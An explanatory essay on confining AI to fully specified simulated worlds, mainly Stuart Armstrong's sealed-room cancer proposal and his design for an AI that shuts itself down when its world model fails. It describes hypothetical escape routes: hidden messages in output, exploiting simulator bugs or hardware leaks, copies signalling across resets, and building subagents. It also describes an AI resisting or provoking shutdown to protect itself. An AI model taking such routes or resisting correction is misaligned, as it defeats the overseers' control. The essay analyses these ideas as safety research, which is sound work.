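# Confining an AI to a fully specified simulated world: the proposals, their appeal and their limits

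## What it means to confine an AI to a specified world

Confining an AI to a fully specified simulated world is an AI safety approach that aims to get useful work from a powerful system without letting it act on the real world. People completely specify an artificial world, such as a simulated room, a toy physics or a system of logic, and give the AI a goal that refers to nothing outside it. They watch what the AI does there, change the setup and run it again if the result is bad, and use whatever is helpful in the real world. The approach is a variant of the older AI box, which is any arrangement meant to stop an AI from affecting the world except through channels its operators chose.

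### Ordinary boxes and the trouble with answers

People usually picture a box as a computer with no network connection and a terminal where a person reads what the AI writes. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore name two difficulties: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from talking its keepers into releasing it.

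Confining an AI takes more engineering than unplugging a network cable. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) listed what a container must do. It must block unintended channels, including radio interference and the remains of deleted files on a disk. It must also keep accurate logs, let researchers repeat a run and get the same result, and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. They knew of no software that met every requirement, but they believed engineers could build it from existing parts and a few new ones.

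Even a confined AI would need an output, or there would be no reason to run it, and people will act on that output. A recipe for a drug may do something its readers did not expect. An image may hide a message, or code that exploits the software displaying it. Conversation is riskier still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a boxed AI and persuaded volunteer gatekeepers to let him out, although they stood to lose money. A commenter on *The hardcore AI box experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that getting usable information out safely is harder than boxing the AI physically. Operators can limit the output, say to a handful of multiple-choice answers. That works, but Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the AI much less useful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, at second hand, as calling a simulated world that lets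 no information out "impossible, or at least pointless".

### A specified world and the machine that runs it

A specified world is one whose states, rules and allowed actions people have written down in full, so that nothing in it depends on nature. In symbols, it consists of a set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of actions A, and a rule T that fixes what comes next:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

If the world involves chance, T gives exact probabilities instead. A fully specified world can still surprise its makers, because the consequences of a few rules may be very hard to work out. But it contains no further facts of the kind a chemist discovers in a laboratory.

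Chess is almost a fully specified world. A state is the position of the pieces plus details such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. The actions are the legal moves, and none of them affects anything outside the game. The one gap, which is easy to overlook, is that the rules don't determine which legal reply an opponent will choose. If the opponent is a person, that information comes from outside the specification. Designers can close the gap by using a second program as the opponent, or by asking a question that covers every possible reply, as a "mate in three" puzzle does.

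The implementation is the real program and hardware that run a specified world. A computer running a chess program uses memory and power, gives off heat, and has users who may have bet on the game. None of this appears in the rules of chess. The implementation can also break the rules, for example when a programming error lets a pawn move backwards.

Hardware also departs from the specification. In silent data corruption, a machine returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) lists chip faults, radiation and software bugs among the causes. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect the training of a model of Gemini's size every one to two weeks. Xia, Xu and colleagues also deliberately flipped bits while training small language models. Faults in the part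 of the computation that works out how words relate to each other barely changed the usual measure of training error at the time, but led to the largest deviation by the end. Training a language model differs from running a simulated world, but both use the same kind of chips, so a large simulation that ran for months would presumably stray from its specification now and then without anyone noticing.

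A leak is any influence between the specified world and the real one that the specification does not mention. If the specified world is a chess game, a stray particle that flips a bit and turns a bishop into a knight is an inward leak. A computation leaks outward when it changes the machine's radio emissions or disturbs the memory around it. Babcock and colleagues cite RowHammer, an attack in which ordinary memory accesses corrupt neighbouring data, and which has worked from inside a JavaScript interpreter. By this definition, information also leaks when a person reads the winning move off the screen, since the rules of chess do not mention spectators. Operators allow this leak deliberately, because the arrangement would be useless without it.

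### Two goals that both sound like winning at chess

Chess has been a standard example in arguments about AI risk since Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would do harm without special precautions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a fuller version, in which the robot's utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises this score will try to prevent people from unplugging it. Computing power and money would help it win, so it will also try to get those, even by burglary if necessary.

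*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, calls this a major mistake. It argues that people define the space a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. Stealing a computer is not in the space, so the program never evaluates it as a strategy.

The two sides are describing different machines. Omohundro's robot maximises a count of real games, which depends on whether a real machine stays switched on. The program in the Utrecht post looks for checkmate from a given position. This is a goal over the model, meaning that success depends only on what happens in the specified world, not on the computer running it. The program's score is a function u(s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ) of states and moves alone. Cutting the power halfway through the search makes no line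 of play better or worse; a move that forces mate in three still forces it. By the post's own account, the argument no longer holds once a program's actions extend beyond chess, as with an armed military drone that has learned the game. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because "win at chess" fairly describes both goals, and both machines might play exactly the same moves over a single game.

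### Four claims

Someone who says that an AI in a specified world is safe may mean any of these:

- The AI cannot reach the outside. None of its actions has an effect there, apart from what passes through the chosen channels.
- It does not know of the outside. Its picture of the world stops at the edge of the specified one.
- It does not care about the outside. Its goal attaches no value to anything that happens there.
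- It can send out only what some independent test has checked.

A simple chess program plausibly satisfies all of these conditions, so they are easy to confuse. A more capable system can satisfy some without the others, and different proposals rely on different ones.

Whether an AI can reach the outside world depends on how its simulated world is implemented, so studying that world's rules, such as the rules of chess, cannot settle the question. *On Controllability of AI* reports a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The result covers arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out proving that a particular small program, written to be verified, behaves well. But simulators are seldom small. Babcock and colleagues observe that to an AI playing a video game, the game's bugs would be as much a part of its world as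 electricity is of ours, and human players have already used such bugs to run their own code. Every proposed world must run on a real machine, so each proposal relies at least partly on the claim that the AI cannot escape through the implementation. Experiments in which AIs exploit faults in their simulators are evidence about that claim.

*Boxing an AI?* (tailcalled, 2015), another LessWrong post, makes the purest version of the claim that ignorance can confine an AI. It argues that an AI connected to a sufficiently advanced game, and not told about the box, cannot escape because it does not know the box is there. Several people replied that a clever AI would guess it was in a box, either from the limits on its computing power or by the same reasoning that leads some humans to suspect they live in a simulation. tailcalled answered that a guess is not evidence, and that an AI in a simple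 and lawful world would have too little information about people to manipulate them. One commenter proposed Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as a world that would reveal nothing about the one outside. Another asked what use such an AI would be.

The last question seems the most damaging, because the information that makes an AI useful to people is often information about people. A language model trained on human writing has this information from the start. Confinement still relies heavily on ignorance in simulated societies whose members do not know they are simulated. Ignorance is also the starting point for designs in which an AI treats its model as the whole of reality and shuts itself down when the model fails.

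An AI that is indifferent to the outside world can still know everything about it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong relies on indifference in his proposal *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, in which an AI treats a simulated patient in a sealed room and has preferences only about the room. Armstrong adds that the AI must be indifferent to later versions of itself, and suggests resetting it between runs or making it discount the future heavily. Proposals to copy designs from an AI that optimises a toy world also rely on indifference.

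Commenters on his post disagreed about whether this can work. One objected that the AI's motivation includes reality as long as reality has a causal influence on the model. For example, an AI that wants to win an online shooting game has a reason to find out who the other players are and harass them. As in the chess example, the other players' moves come from outside the specification. A second reader replied that Armstrong's AI is given its model and does not infer one, so the room is a very large mathematics problem, like finding the shortest path through a maze. Planning programs of this sort exist, though the same reader acknowledged that building a powerful one is a different problem. A third thought that any AI able to improve itself would form its own models, so safety would require a proof that none of them ever contained more than the room.

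This third objection is strongest against systems that learn, because their designers train them and then try to find out what goal they have acquired, rather than writing the goal in. Indifference also does not protect the real world from accidents. If an action inside the model happened to affect the real world, an AI whose goal gave that world no value would have no reason to avoid harming it.

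Checking an AI's output does not depend on what the AI knows or wants. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that cheap, reliable hardware can verify a mathematical proof regardless of who or what produced it. Restricting an AI to outputting checked proofs relies on this claim, as does trust in the computer-checked AI mathematics of 2026. Safeguarded AI would extend the idea from theorems to actions by verifying an AI's plans against a model of the real world. However, a check covers only the property it tests and the channel it guards. A program that rejects illegal chess moves will still accept a legal blunder, and it has no effect on the machine's radio emissions.

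### The Cartesian boundary

The idea of an "outside" assumes a clean border between an agent and its world. Writers on AI call this the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the boundary with a character, Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in it can change him. A second character, Emmy, acts in the real world. She has no fixed input and output channels, and she is smaller than the world she has to model. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

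AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined as a formal standard for general intelligence, is the mathematical version of Alexei. At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward. An environment is a function ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), which gives the probability of a series of percepts given a series of actions. The environment can affect AIXI only through these percepts, so the formalism cannot express an event such as a rock falling on AIXI's processor. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a dualist because nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy, the rule by which it picks actions.

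The belief that nothing in the world can change the agent is false and dangerous for a robot, but it is true by construction for an AI solving a chess problem, because no move on the board changes the player. Armstrong uses this point when he calls his proposal an inverse of AIXI's boundary. AIXI acts on the real world as if it existed in an abstract one, while his AI exists in the real world and acts on an abstract one.

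This boundary, though, exists only in the specification. Like Emmy, the computer that runs the chess solver is made of the same matter as its surroundings. It heats them, and a power cut or a stray particle can stop or alter its computation without passing through any input channel. There is also no finished theory of agents that lack the boundary. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair, a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as products of the same laws that produce its percepts. They proved that it can fail to learn even an environment that only repeats each action back, if an adversary picks the actions. Whether it would fail if it chose its own actions is still open. A more elaborate variant avoids the problem but assumes unlimited computing power.

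### Inspect, correct, rerun

A specified world is attractive because people don't have to get everything right in advance. They may have to with a powerful AI in an ordinary box because, as Babcock and colleagues put it, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. In a specified world, people can stop the run at any state and inspect all of it. They can also change one rule, go back to s₀ and start again with everything else exactly as it was. A chess programmer who forgot the rule against castling out of check will see the program make that move, and can fix it in an afternoon by adding the rule. Armstrong hopes that a flawed definition of "cured" in a simulated patient would do about as little harm. He says this approach suits humans because they are good at understanding things after the fact.

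If people change the simulated world and run the AI again, each run must start afresh. An AI that carried memories from one run to the next could learn about the people changing its world, and would have a reason to plan for what they might do. Repetition is risky even with a perfect reset, because each round of correction selects for results that people approve of, and Armstrong warns that human approval is not safe to optimise for. After enough rounds, the process may end up selecting whatever looks best to the person deciding when to stop.

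## Armstrong's sealed room: curing a simulated patient

Stuart Armstrong posted *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* on 24 August 2015, according to *New(ish) AI control ideas*, his index of proposals for controlling AI. He had started the series earlier that year, while a researcher at Oxford, on a solitary retreat sponsored by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He began the retreat by listing the usual objections to such proposals, including that the AI is much smarter than its keepers, that its goal is badly defined, that it can manipulate people, and that unrestricted search is dangerous. The sealed room is an attempt to cope with a very smart AI and a badly defined goal. Armstrong acknowledges that it does less to address the danger of search.

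### The room and the goal

Armstrong starts with an extremely detailed model of a sealed room and everything in it. The room holds one human and enough food, drink, air, energy and entertainment for a month. It also holds medical equipment, which might include programmable surgical tools, apparatus for mixing chemicals, and a loudspeaker for talking to the patient. The AI sends commands into the room through defined input channels and gets information back through defined output channels.

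The people who write the model give the patient advanced cancer. They also define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can, and the AI's goal is to find a series of commands that leaves the patient meeting that definition. In the notation for specified worlds, the patient and the tumour belong to the starting state s₀, the commands are the actions a₁ to aₙ, and the score depends on whether the final state meets the definition. The AI's secondary goal is to output the results of its process so that people can study them.

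Armstrong calls this the ultimate AI box because it has no "rest of the universe". With an ordinary box, engineers start with a machine in the real world and try to cut it off from everything else, either with hardware or by restricting what the AI wants. The model of the sealed room includes walls, air and scalpels, but no corridor behind the walls and no computer running the simulation. An AI whose goal covers only this model cannot raise its score by getting out, because no state of the model corresponds to being out. The computer running the AI is still in the real world, so its operators still have to guard against leaks.

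The proposal also differs from the Oracle AI that Armstrong had studied with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An Oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions, and they found that even this presents considerable challenges. It addresses its answers to people, whereas the AI in the sealed room sends commands to surgical tools, and people read the commands afterwards.

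### From a dead patient to a cure

Armstrong expects the AI to start by killing the patient, because the definition of a cure will have a flaw that nobody noticed. Suppose the definition requires only a beating heart and no living tumour cells. The AI might take out the heart, keep it beating in a bath of nutrients and burn everything else. This is an unintended solution, an outcome that meets the goal as written but not as intended. In a hospital it would kill a real person, but in the simulation people read the record, add to the definition that the patient must have a working brain in a living body, restore the room to s₀ and run the AI again.

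On the second run the AI might cut out every organ the tumour has touched and leave the patient attached to machines. People then add the requirement that the patient can eat, walk and talk unaided, and perhaps give the AI better equipment for making drugs. Armstrong thinks that after a few rounds like this the AI is likely to cure the cancer in a way that roughly meets their requirements.

The simulated cure is useful only for its method. People would study which compound the AI mixed, what it did to the tumour and what state it left the patient in, and then try to do the same for real patients. This step from a simulated result to a real one is called transfer. If the room is detailed enough, Armstrong thinks people can probably adapt the method directly. Otherwise they can give the simulated patients different cancers and compare the AI's approaches, or require one approach that works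 on all of them. That requirement would rule out a cure that depends on a quirk of one simulated patient, but it would not catch an error that every version of the room shares, such as a mistake in the simulated chemistry.

### The conditions

Above all, the AI must be indifferent to the real world and to later versions of itself. Armstrong suggests securing this through resets, a heavy discount on the future, and a rigorously programmed definition of the problem.

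Resetting alone may not be enough. In the comments on the original 2015 version of *New(ish) AI control ideas*, readers discussed a gatekeeper who keeps restoring an AI to an earlier state to catch it giving inconsistent answers. One pointed out that a clever AI would suspect this and could stick to answers that every copy would also choose. Another suggested that the copies could store information in the interrogator. One copy would choose words that shift how the interrogator talks, and a later copy would look for the shift. Both tricks require an AI that cares what its copies achieve, so a reset is much more reassuring when the AI is indifferent to its copies.

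One of Armstrong's suggestions for securing that indifference comes from *Acausal trade barriers*, a post from March 2015. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other, for instance because they reason alike. His example has two AIs, Clippy, which values only paperclips, and Stapley, which values only staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They reason identically, so whatever one chooses, the other chooses too. If both make the other's item, each gets ten of what it values, and if both make their own, each gets one. So they cooperate without any contact.

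Armstrong breaks up this arrangement by changing Clippy's utility p to

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

Here X is the almost certain event that switches Clippy on, so the subtracted term is the expected number of paperclips if Clippy had never run. When both cooperate, Stapley would have made the ten paperclips anyway, since it cannot tell that Clippy is missing, so p′ is 10 − 10 = 0. When both are selfish, nothing else would have made Clippy's one paperclip, so p′ is 1 − 0 = 1. The same change to Stapley's utility has the same effect, so both AIs now choose to be selfish. An AI in the sealed room with this kind of goal would gain nothing from help that other runs would have given it anyway.

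Armstrong admitted in the post that acausal trade still confused him and that he had substituted a simpler problem he understood better. One commenter worried that an AI rewarded for its own impact might replace other helpful agents with its own subagents to get the credit. The formula is probably best read as a sketch of what indifference would have to mean, and it is far from being a component that somebody could install.

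Armstrong also suggests that the powerful AI write a small program, a subagent, and that only the subagent operate the tools. Limits on a program's storage and speed are hard to define exactly on a real computer, where the program may find resources that nobody counted. They are exact if the subagent runs on an abstract computer that the designers add to the model, and this computer does not have to obey the physics of the room. Armstrong would like to move as much of the AI as possible into the model, and ultimately all of it. He developed this idea into a design for an AI that shuts itself down when its model fails.

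The AI might also build a second general intelligence inside the room, out of laboratory equipment or even the patient, and leave the cure to it. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a problem for any agent that is part of its world, since the agent must either reason without creating intelligent subsystems or keep them weak, contained or aligned with its goals. Armstrong considers the risk low because the second intelligence should also want to affect only the room. That seems a little hasty, because an intelligence built as a tool could have goals its builder did not intend, just as the AI itself could.

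Armstrong's precaution is to ask the AI after each run whether the room ever contained a general intelligence, according to some imperfect definition, and to change the room until the answer is no. He advises against making "no general intelligence" part of the goal, because the AI would then have a reason to look for a mind that the definition does not cover, which it lacks if people only ask. The precaution depends on the AI answering truthfully, and indifference does not ensure that. The AI would have no motive to lie, but it would also have no motive to get the answer right unless its goal includes answering correctly. Changing the room until the answer is no also favors rooms in which any mind falls outside the definition. This effect is far weaker than that of the AI's own search, since people will try dozens of rooms while the AI considers perhaps billions of plans.

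Finally, Armstrong wants the simulated patient to be obedient and dumb. If the patient is obedient, the AI never needs to work out manipulation techniques that might accidentally work on the people reading the record. The AI could not use a dumb patient for complicated tasks such as building another mind.

### Why the output should contain no tricks

In an ordinary box, a superintelligent AI's output is dangerous because influencing its readers may help the AI achieve its goal. For example, it could offer a drug that works but also makes people dependent on its advice. Armstrong's conditions remove this incentive. If two series of commands both cure the patient, they get the same score, even if one has a message hidden in the order of its chemical steps, designed to persuade readers to connect the computer to the internet. Composing the message takes effort and gains the AI nothing, because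 what happens after someone reads it doesn't count toward the AI's goal.

The argument covers only deliberate tricks. An AI that is indifferent between a clean cure and one with a dangerous by-product may produce either. But it should not try to manipulate the reader, and a manipulative message is unlikely to arise by chance because it has to be very specific. Armstrong relies on the same reasoning in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, a follow-up from March 2016, when he says that people may look at the AI's perverse solutions, although this is generally unwise. He makes an exception for virtual worlds that contain human-like minds. The AI might have a reason to manipulate those minds, so he favors leaving them out.

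### The people who edit the model

Several readers of the original post doubted that the real world would stay irrelevant. One imagined the AI working out that its patients keep getting cancer because people in the real world give it to them, so the only true cure is to take over that world and stop them. The reply was that the goal should therefore refer entirely to the model, and that people should reset the AI between episodes. The critic answered with the example of the online shooting game, in which real players affect the result.

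People who edit the room also affect the result, but whether this matters depends on the goal. If the goal is defined over the model, the tumour is a given, like the position in a chess problem, and the decision to put it there is not an event in the room's history. Editing the model tomorrow creates a different problem and does not change the value of any plan for today's problem. But if the goal is to keep patients in the simulator free of cancer, the editors help determine success, and the critic is right. Such a goal depends on what happens on a real machine over time, as does the goal of Omohundro's chess robot.

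Programmers could directly write a goal defined over the model into a planner. If they instead trained an AI over thousands of episodes, rewarding it whenever a patient recovered, its behaviour during training would fit either goal, and Armstrong's post does not explain how to tell them apart.

### Can an AI with a fixed model invent anything?

The defence against the editing objection is that the AI takes its model as given and never revises it. In response, one commenter complained that an AI unable to correct a wrong model isn't a very good AI. He agreed that a simulation of blood flow, a tumour and a scalpel would yield a superb surgical machine, but he had hoped for an AI that would surprise him. He thought a machine with a fixed model could use tools well but could never invent one, since it could not add the new tool to its model.

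The last step confuses the rules of the room with its state. An AI that builds a new kind of clamp changes the room's state but not its rules. The rules already determine how steel bends, so the AI can work out what the clamp will do without learning a new rule. Similarly, a chess program can find moves that no one has played without revising the rules of chess. Another reader made a similar point by asking whether humans can invent anything, given that they have only a handful of predefined particles to work with. Others suggested putting a machine shop in the room, or noted that the AI could design a new drug molecule.

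The same critic argued, more convincingly, that anyone able to model the problem that precisely could give the model and the tools to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves solutions by random variation and selection, and get something almost as good. If so, most of the value lies in the model, and a superintelligent AI adds danger but little benefit. How much it adds presumably depends on how hard the search is. A simple program might be enough to choose between a few surgical procedures, but there are so many possible drug molecules that a better search method could make a great difference.

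An AI working within a fixed model cannot discover that the model is wrong. One reader proposed that the simulation suspend itself whenever it goes too far into scientifically uncertain territory. People would then either abandon the run or do a real experiment, feed in the result and let the simulation continue. He thought this would be a good way to build an artificial scientist. But it would give up the feature that answered the editing objection, because information from the real world would arrive in the middle of a run. The AI's success would depend on what people chose to test and what they reported. The simulation's rules would not determine those choices, just as the rules of chess do not determine a human opponent's moves.

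The commenter who wanted a proof that no model the AI forms ever includes anything outside the room saw nothing wrong with running a solver that searches possible arrangements of the room for the best score, but he objected that this is not a self-improving AI. He also noticed that the patient is a source of information. An AI that studies a detailed human being has an example of a mind that depends on a physical body, and might start to wonder about its own. Armstrong's argument is most convincing for a pure planner, and it is unclear how powerful a pure planner can be.

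### The patient

The first comment below the post objected that if an excellent simulation of a human with cancer is conscious, Armstrong has designed a torture chamber. Armstrong replied that he hadn't considered this. He said the cancer patient was only the first example that occurred to him and that safer ones must exist. He thought deliberate torture was very unlikely, though a painful death was possible, and said he knew people who might volunteer if it cured cancer. The commenter conceded that "torture" was a loose word, but pointed out that the patient may face long periods of intense pain unless someone instructs the AI to use anaesthetic before it cuts.

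The objection is more serious than the exchange suggests, because the procedure relies on failed attempts. Armstrong expects the AI to kill its first patient, and each time the definition is corrected, the procedure starts again with another patient in s₀. A volunteer whose brain served as the template would consent once, but the copies would undergo every run. Nobody knows whether such a simulation would be conscious. A more faithful simulation would produce a more useful cure, but it would also make the possibility of consciousness harder to dismiss.

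Another reader mentioned making the patient brain-dead. This would remove most of the moral problem and fit Armstrong's later advice, given for safety reasons, to keep human-like minds out of virtual worlds. But people would then have to test a treatment on real patients to find out whether it damages memory or causes pain.

### How good the model has to be

Armstrong says that the full version needs a nearly perfect model of the human and the room, and at the very least whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain detailed enough to behave as the original would. That requirement alone puts it far out of reach. Kugele et al. argue in *Virtually Impossible* that researchers cannot at present justify drawing conclusions about real people from virtual ones. Researchers would have to show that virtual humans have control structures, environments and interactions with those environments sufficiently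 similar to those of real humans, and that their histories have given them human-like adaptations. Some of this matters less for a tumour than for behaviour, since a cancer drug's effect on cells presumably does not depend on the patient's upbringing. But artificial humans also lack our bodily substrate, as Kugele et al. note, and a cure for cancer depends on that substrate.

Armstrong makes two suggestions for a less perfect model. The AI could produce a limited subagent, which people would run in an environment close to the ideal room, ready to stop it if anything looked dangerous. Or it could return a broad category of strategies that includes the best one, rather than the best strategy itself. He does not claim that either works, and calls the problem unsolved. He adds that people can already specify some abstract, mathematical problems completely, which brings the idea close to running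 a proof-finding AI with a proof checker.

By 2016 Armstrong had found a more modest use for models known to be imperfect. The follow-up post describes giving the AI a library of potential drugs and the details of a site on a protein, and asking which drugs would bind there. The drugs it picked would bind in the model but not necessarily in reality. If chemists tested its top thousand suggestions, Armstrong thinks they would probably either find one that really binds or discover that their models of molecules are very bad. He calls this testing models to destruction. The method wouldn't produce a finished cure, but it needs neither a simulated patient nor perfect physics, because chemists check the AI's suggestions with real experiments.

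### What repeated correction selects for

The follow-up also describes an unintended solution that people would fail to notice. People give the AI detailed biological and epidemiological information and ask it to cure the flu. It designs a virus that rewires people's DNA to make them almost immune. The tests succeed and people release the virus, which kills everyone a few years later and so makes flu impossible. Armstrong concludes that people have to understand how a solution works and also know that it works in no other way. The sealed room would be a poor test of this because its patient has supplies for a month, so a treatment that kills after two years would look like a complete success.

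The flu virus illustrates why Armstrong warns against selecting repeatedly for human approval. Obvious failures never survive that process. Subtle ones do.

A simple calculation shows how the risk grows. Suppose that each rerun has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a harmful solution that passes inspection, and that the reruns are independent. The chance that a single rerun yields no such solution is 0.99, and the chance that a hundred reruns yield none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. So the chance of at least one is

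1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. With ten reruns it is just under 10 per cent, and it passes one half at the sixty-ninth. The 1 per cent is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one.

The result applies most directly if people carry out all hundred reruns, for example to find cures for a hundred different cancers. If they stop at the first solution that passes inspection, the risk depends on how often harmful solutions pass compared with good ones. Suppose half of reruns yield a good solution and 1 per cent yield a harmful one that passes. The first solution to pass is then harmful in about 2 per cent of cases. If the problem is so hard that only one rerun in fifty yields a good solution, the figure rises to a third. This kind of search is therefore least trustworthy on difficult problems, which are the ones for which people would most want a superintelligent AI.

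Real reruns would not be independent either. The same inspectors would examine every result, so if they missed a type of harm once, they would probably miss it again. For a given average rate of failure, this makes a hundred reruns less likely to contain at least one hidden failure, but more likely to contain many. The rate may also change as people tighten the definition. Each correction removes a failure that somebody noticed and leaves the unnoticed ones, so the proportion of remaining solutions with hidden faults could rise. It could also fall if the corrections teach people what to look for.

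### Testing in the room and then releasing the AI

Armstrong also argues that good behaviour in the sealed room would not show that an AI could be trusted in a real hospital. People might watch it treat simulated patients well, but the real world is very different from a stripped-down, controlled virtual one, so they could not infer that it would behave well there too. This part of the post bears directly on current practice, because developers now routinely test AI systems in simulated settings before release.

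The AI in Armstrong's sealed room is safe because it does not care about anything outside. To work in a real hospital, it would need a goal that refers to real patients, and with that goal it could gain from acquiring resources, influencing doctors and preventing people from switching it off. It had no reason to do any of these in the room, so even a perfect record there would be no evidence of whether it would do them in the hospital.

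Armstrong allows people to use virtual worlds to study how AIs go wrong, since this could suggest how to control AIs elsewhere. But he warns that the more closely the virtual world resembles the real one, the more likely the AI is to create something there that would be dangerous in reality, or even dangerous to look at.

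## An AI that shuts itself down when its world model fails

The argument for the sealed room assumes that the computer runs the room faithfully, and the proposal does not cover what the AI should do otherwise. Armstrong took up this problem in his 2016 follow-up, *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*. He points out that sealed boxes and Cartesian boundaries are simplified descriptions of physical things, so they are only partly true. Even a boundary that held perfectly in our best physics could fail, because the physics may be wrong or incomplete. A model is exactly true only within itself. A virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, is a model that people try to implement exactly on real hardware. Armstrong's AI runs inside such a machine, knows the machine's rules, and switches itself off when it concludes that the machine has stopped following them.

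### Two hypotheses and a button

The AI has a model of the entire virtual machine, including the part that is the AI itself. It weighs two hypotheses:

- H1: the model is entirely correct about the virtual world.
- H2: bits in the virtual world sometimes flip at random.

Under H2, the AI's universe appears slightly unreliable to it because something real, such as a faulty chip or a person editing the memory, is keeping the program from running as written. The AI can suspect interference without any concept of chips or people. Finding that it has abilities its model cannot explain would also be evidence for H2.

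The virtual world contains a button, B, which stops the whole machine, AI included, and sends people a signal. The AI tries to maximise

u* = r^T((u | H1) + (2 | H2))

Here u is a score between 0 and 1 for what happens in the virtual world, and T is the time step at which the AI presses B. The discount factor r is slightly below 1, so each step of delay shrinks the whole payoff a little. The 2 is the payoff if H2 is true, and it is more than u can ever reach. Armstrong's notation is loose, but the natural reading weights each term by its probability. If the AI gives H2 the probability q, then pressing B at time T with a score of u is worth

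r^T((1 − q)u + 2q)

An AI that is sure of H1 works until further improvement no longer justifies the delay, and then presses B to finish. An AI that is sure of H2 gets 2r^T whatever it does in the virtual world, so it presses B at once.

### How much suspicion it takes

Most cases fall somewhere between these two. Suppose that pressing now would give u = 0.5, while working for one more step would raise it to 0.6. The AI presses now if

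0.5(1 − q) + 2q > r(0.6(1 − q) + 2q)

With r = 0.99, this holds only when q is above about 82 per cent, so an AI that thought there was a 75 per cent chance that something was interfering with its world would carry on working. With r = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. If r is below about 0.83, the AI presses immediately even when it is certain that nothing is wrong, because the extra 0.1 is not worth waiting for.

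So the safety of the design depends heavily on r, which ordinarily sets how patient the AI is. Armstrong asks for an r close to 1, and a useful AI needs one. At r = 0.9, an AI that is sure of H1 would rather stop with half its possible score than wait seven steps for all of it. At r = 0.99, it would wait up to 68 steps.

The threshold also depends on how much the next step would raise the score. At r = 0.99, if one more step would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.9, the AI ignores any suspicion of interference below 95 per cent. If the step would raise it only to 0.51, the threshold is about 20 per cent. The AI therefore pays least attention to signs of interference when it is progressing fastest, and a sudden gain in ability caused by a fault might look like fast progress.

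Designers could instead change the payoff under H2. The table gives the level of suspicion at which the AI presses in the original example, where one more step raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Payoff under H2 | r = 0.999 | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99% | 94% | 40% |
| 2 | 98% | 82% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 0.4% |

Armstrong acknowledged in the post that the definition of u* could probably be improved and might involve unfortunate trade-offs. In June 2016 he published a repair, *AIs in virtual worlds*, in which the AI earns a reward every turn and designers can set the reward for shutting down, R′, as high as they like. He proved that they can pick two levels of suspicion, p and q, such that the AI always shuts down above p and never shuts down below q, as long as

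f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ, where f(x) = (1 − x)/x

and γ is the discount rate, which does the same job as r. The proof takes the extreme cases. To guarantee a shutdown above p, R′ must beat the best that waiting could offer, which is to learn the truth next turn and then, if the model is right, earn the maximum reward forever. To guarantee that the AI keeps working below q, R′ must be worth less than carrying on for the minimum reward and never learning anything. An R′ that meets both conditions exists when the inequality holds.

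The two levels can be far apart. With γ = 0.99, designers who want to guarantee shutdown when the AI's suspicion is above 50 per cent can guarantee continued work only when it is below about 1 per cent. Between those levels, what the AI does depends on the circumstances. Designers can raise the lower level to about 39 per cent by letting the AI stay suspicious for a hundred turns before it has to stop, but a compromised AI may then run for that long. The repair is an improvement because it lets designers control the threshold, but it needs a very large payoff. In this example, R′ must exceed 10,000, while the AI can never earn more than 100 by working.

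### Would the AI want interference?

An AI that gets a higher payoff under H2 would presumably prefer H2 to be true. Armstrong had good reason to accept this, because the opposite preference is worse. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, studies an AI whose programmers can press a shutdown button. It proves that the AI will sacrifice some payoff to prevent the press if the payoff after a press is too low, and to cause the press if that payoff is too high. In the second case, the AI might even do harm deliberately to make people press the button. In Armstrong's design, interference takes the place of the button press.

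An earlier design of Armstrong's failed at prevention. In *How the virtual AI controls itself*, Armstrong (2015) described a program that returns an answer only if the same program, running on its exact machine with its exact memory, would return it, and only if the answer's expected score in the unaltered virtual world is high enough. The program would have no reason to accept offers to change its world. If someone gave it more memory, it would no longer be the same program, so it could no longer assume that the specified program could work out everything it did. Armstrong thought it would reject small offers of extra resources and be indifferent to large ones.

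By March 2016 Armstrong had abandoned a version of this idea in which the AI would look for the best action that a certain machine, A, could compute, knowing that it was machine A. He had hoped that such an AI could be aware of the real world and keep working without using that knowledge. But its reasoning works only while it remains machine A, so "I will not modify myself" becomes "I will prevent anyone from modifying me". This gives the AI a goal about the real world, and Armstrong feared that it might set aside an isolated part of itself to manipulate that world. The H1/H2 design avoids this by having the AI quit instead of defending itself.

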